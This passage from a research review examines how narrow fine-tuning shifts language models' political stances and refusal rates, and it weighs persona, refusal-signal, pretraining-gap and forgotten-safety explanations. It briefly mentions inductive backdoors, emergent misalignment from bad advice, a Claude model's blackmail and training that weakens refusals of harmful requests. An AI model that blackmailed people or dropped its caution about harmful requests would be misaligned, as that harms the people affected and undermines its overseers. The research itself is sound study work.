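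Training on ordinary office work had similar effects. Answers to workplace questions, written like a consultant's advice on diversity policy, moved the model left by 0.15. Gemma 3 12B shifted much less, by −0.04 and +0.09. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of general chat data, the left-leaning model kept about half its shift, but the right-leaning one kept a significant shift in only two of ten categories.

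The inferred-speaker explanation fits one set of results less well. Compared with the original model, the right-leaning economics model's score for extreme content rose from 0.09 to 0.28 on prompts that pushed for hard-right views, and from 0.11 to 0.31 on prompts that pushed for hard-left views. A consistent conservative shouldn't become more willing to supply hard-left arguments. The training may have weakened the model's caution about extreme requests in general, as well as changing its politics.

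The results of *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) are even harder to reconcile with the persona account. Terry trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B to name teams from the American South as its favourites and another to name teams from coastal states. He predicted that the first would become more conservative and the second more liberal. Instead, both changed in much the same way, with no clear partisan direction. Each became more favourable to both gun rights and abortion.

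Terry suggests the models may simply have learned to express opinions. The original model usually explained its ratings by saying that an AI has no personal views, while the training data always answered with a definite preference. The fine-tuned models were also less coherent, so some of the change may be noise. The sports data contained little but team names, and it listed nearly a hundred favourites, more than any real fan has, so the models had little basis for inferring what kind of person was speaking. Graham and colleagues also trained models on musical taste, but used full conversational answers from either a country-music fan or a fan of indie and hip-hop, and the political opinions of those models did diverge.

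Betley and colleagues' later paper, *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), has a clearer example of an inferred speaker. According to Terry's summary, a model trained to give 19th-century names for birds began to behave as if it lived in the 19th century. Asking such a model about empire or votes for women would be a good test of whether its political opinions also matched that period.

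### General and topic-specific neurons

Research on explicitly political training shows this spread in more detail. In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a left-leaning and a right-leaning copy of a model on each of six topics: crime, economics, gender, immigration, race and science. For each topic, they then looked for the neurons (single units in the network) whose activity differed most between the two copies. They called neurons that stood out on all six topics "general" (about 4.35% of all neurons) and the others that stood out "topic-specific" (about 0.65%).

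The researchers then copied the activity of these neurons from a right-leaning model into the original. Copying the general neurons made its answers more right-leaning on every topic, while copying the topic-specific ones mainly affected answers on their own topic. This is fairly good evidence that a model has something like an overall political leaning, which training on one issue can shift.

Freezing the general neurons during training reduced the spread to other topics, but freezing randomly chosen neurons didn't. The paper reports a reduction of about 20%, which for Llama 3.1 8B seems to mean that the average measure of spread fell by 0.21, from 0.63 to 0.42, or about a third. Two thirds of the spread remained, so either the method missed some relevant neurons or the model learned the same leaning another way.

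### Scores that move after any training

*A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) casts doubt on what such shifts mean. The researchers fine-tuned four models on eight datasets, half with political text and half without. They gave each model the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 statements that produces a social and an economic score. With four kinds of task per model, there were 16 comparisons for each type of data.

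| Type of training text | Social score changed | Economic score changed |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 15 of 16 | 11 of 16 |
| Political | 13 of 16 | 11 of 16 |

Neutral text changed the scores about as often as political text did, so a study of moral stories that used such a test would need neutral text as a control.

The two studies don't contradict each other, however. Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained on answers that all leaned one way, whereas political text in general may lean both ways or neither. The table also shows only how often scores changed, not how far or in which direction, so two datasets could each produce a significant change while pushing a model towards opposite ends of the scale. Graham and colleagues avoided this problem by training separate copies of a model on left and right answers to the same questions, because any general effect of training should appear in both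 copies.

### A changed opinion with the same refusal rate

None of these political studies measured whether models declined to answer. Zhang, Yang and colleagues had a judge label every reply as left or right, with no category for refusals. Kamal and colleagues discarded the whole test when a fine-tuned model failed to respond to some of the statements, leaving 2,693 of 2,880 results. If any of the 187 missing tests failed because the model refused, the study excluded those refusals from its results.

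A model's opinions can change completely while its refusal rate stays the same. In an invented example, a model receives the same 100 requests both before and after training on right-leaning economics, 50 to argue for stricter gun laws and 50 to argue for looser ones.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Refused to argue for stricter laws | 2 | 8 |
| Refused to argue for looser laws | 8 | 2 |
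| Total refused | 10 | 10 |
| Average stance of its own answers (−1 left, +1 right) | −0.6 | +0.5 |

The total refusal rate is 10% both times, so a study that reported only that number would find no effect. The model might also keep refusing two requests on each side and change only what it says when it answers. Conversely, a model that learns to voice opinions, as Terry's models may have done, could stop declining political questions without leaning further either way.

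### Comparing the explanations

The persona account has three main alternatives, each of which explains some results well and others badly. The first is the shared refusal signal. The second, which Kutasov and colleagues used to explain Claude's blackmail, is that a model reverts to behavior learned in pretraining when its later training doesn't cover a situation. The third is that the model forgets its safety training.

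| Explanation | A result it explains well | A result it explains badly |
|---|---|---|
| The model infers a kind of speaker | Slanted economics answers move views on criminal justice in the same direction | Southern and coastal sports fans end up with similar politics |
| Refusals share one signal | Qwen models trained in English to comply with harmful requests refuse fewer questions about China | Jinx refuses no harmful requests but still refuses about 5% of questions about China |
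| Pretraining habits fill the gaps | Base models trained only on harmless maths sometimes refuse harmful requests | Bad car advice changes GPT-4o's answers to everyday questions it already handled well |
| The model forgets its safety training | Everyday instructions weaken refusals of harmful requests | A GPT-4o without safety training becomes just as misaligned |

The explanation from gaps is close to the persona account, since both involve characters learned in pretraining, but they differ over what makes the model adopt a character. If gaps were enough, training on correct car advice should have done as much harm as training on bad advice, because both leave the same subjects uncovered. It did no such harm, so the content of the answers must matter. Both explanations could apply to the Catholic experiment, which started from a base model. The beliefs may suggest a speaker, and the model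 may draw on pretraining for what such a speaker would refuse.

The persona account explains the widest range of results, but it is the easiest to fit to a result after the fact. Graham and colleagues trained one model on a classical-music snob's answers, and it moved right on some subjects and left on the environment. They attribute this to the character of a snobbish professor, whose views aren't consistently right-wing. That is plausible, but they could have explained a shift to the right on the environment just as easily. Terry stated his prediction beforehand, and it failed. The cheese experiment is stronger evidence, because the documents fixed in advance which values the model should infer.

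Refusals would provide a fairer test because the explanations predict different refusals. A researcher could ask the left-leaning and right-leaning economics models to argue both sides of the same issues. If the models have inferred a speaker, each should refuse more often to argue against the side it was trained on, as the Catholic model did. If training has weakened a shared refusal signal or caused the models to lose the caution they learned earlier, both should refuse less often, whichever side they are asked to argue. The right-leaning model readily supplied extreme arguments for either side, which points towards the second outcome, at least for chat models that have already learned to refuse.
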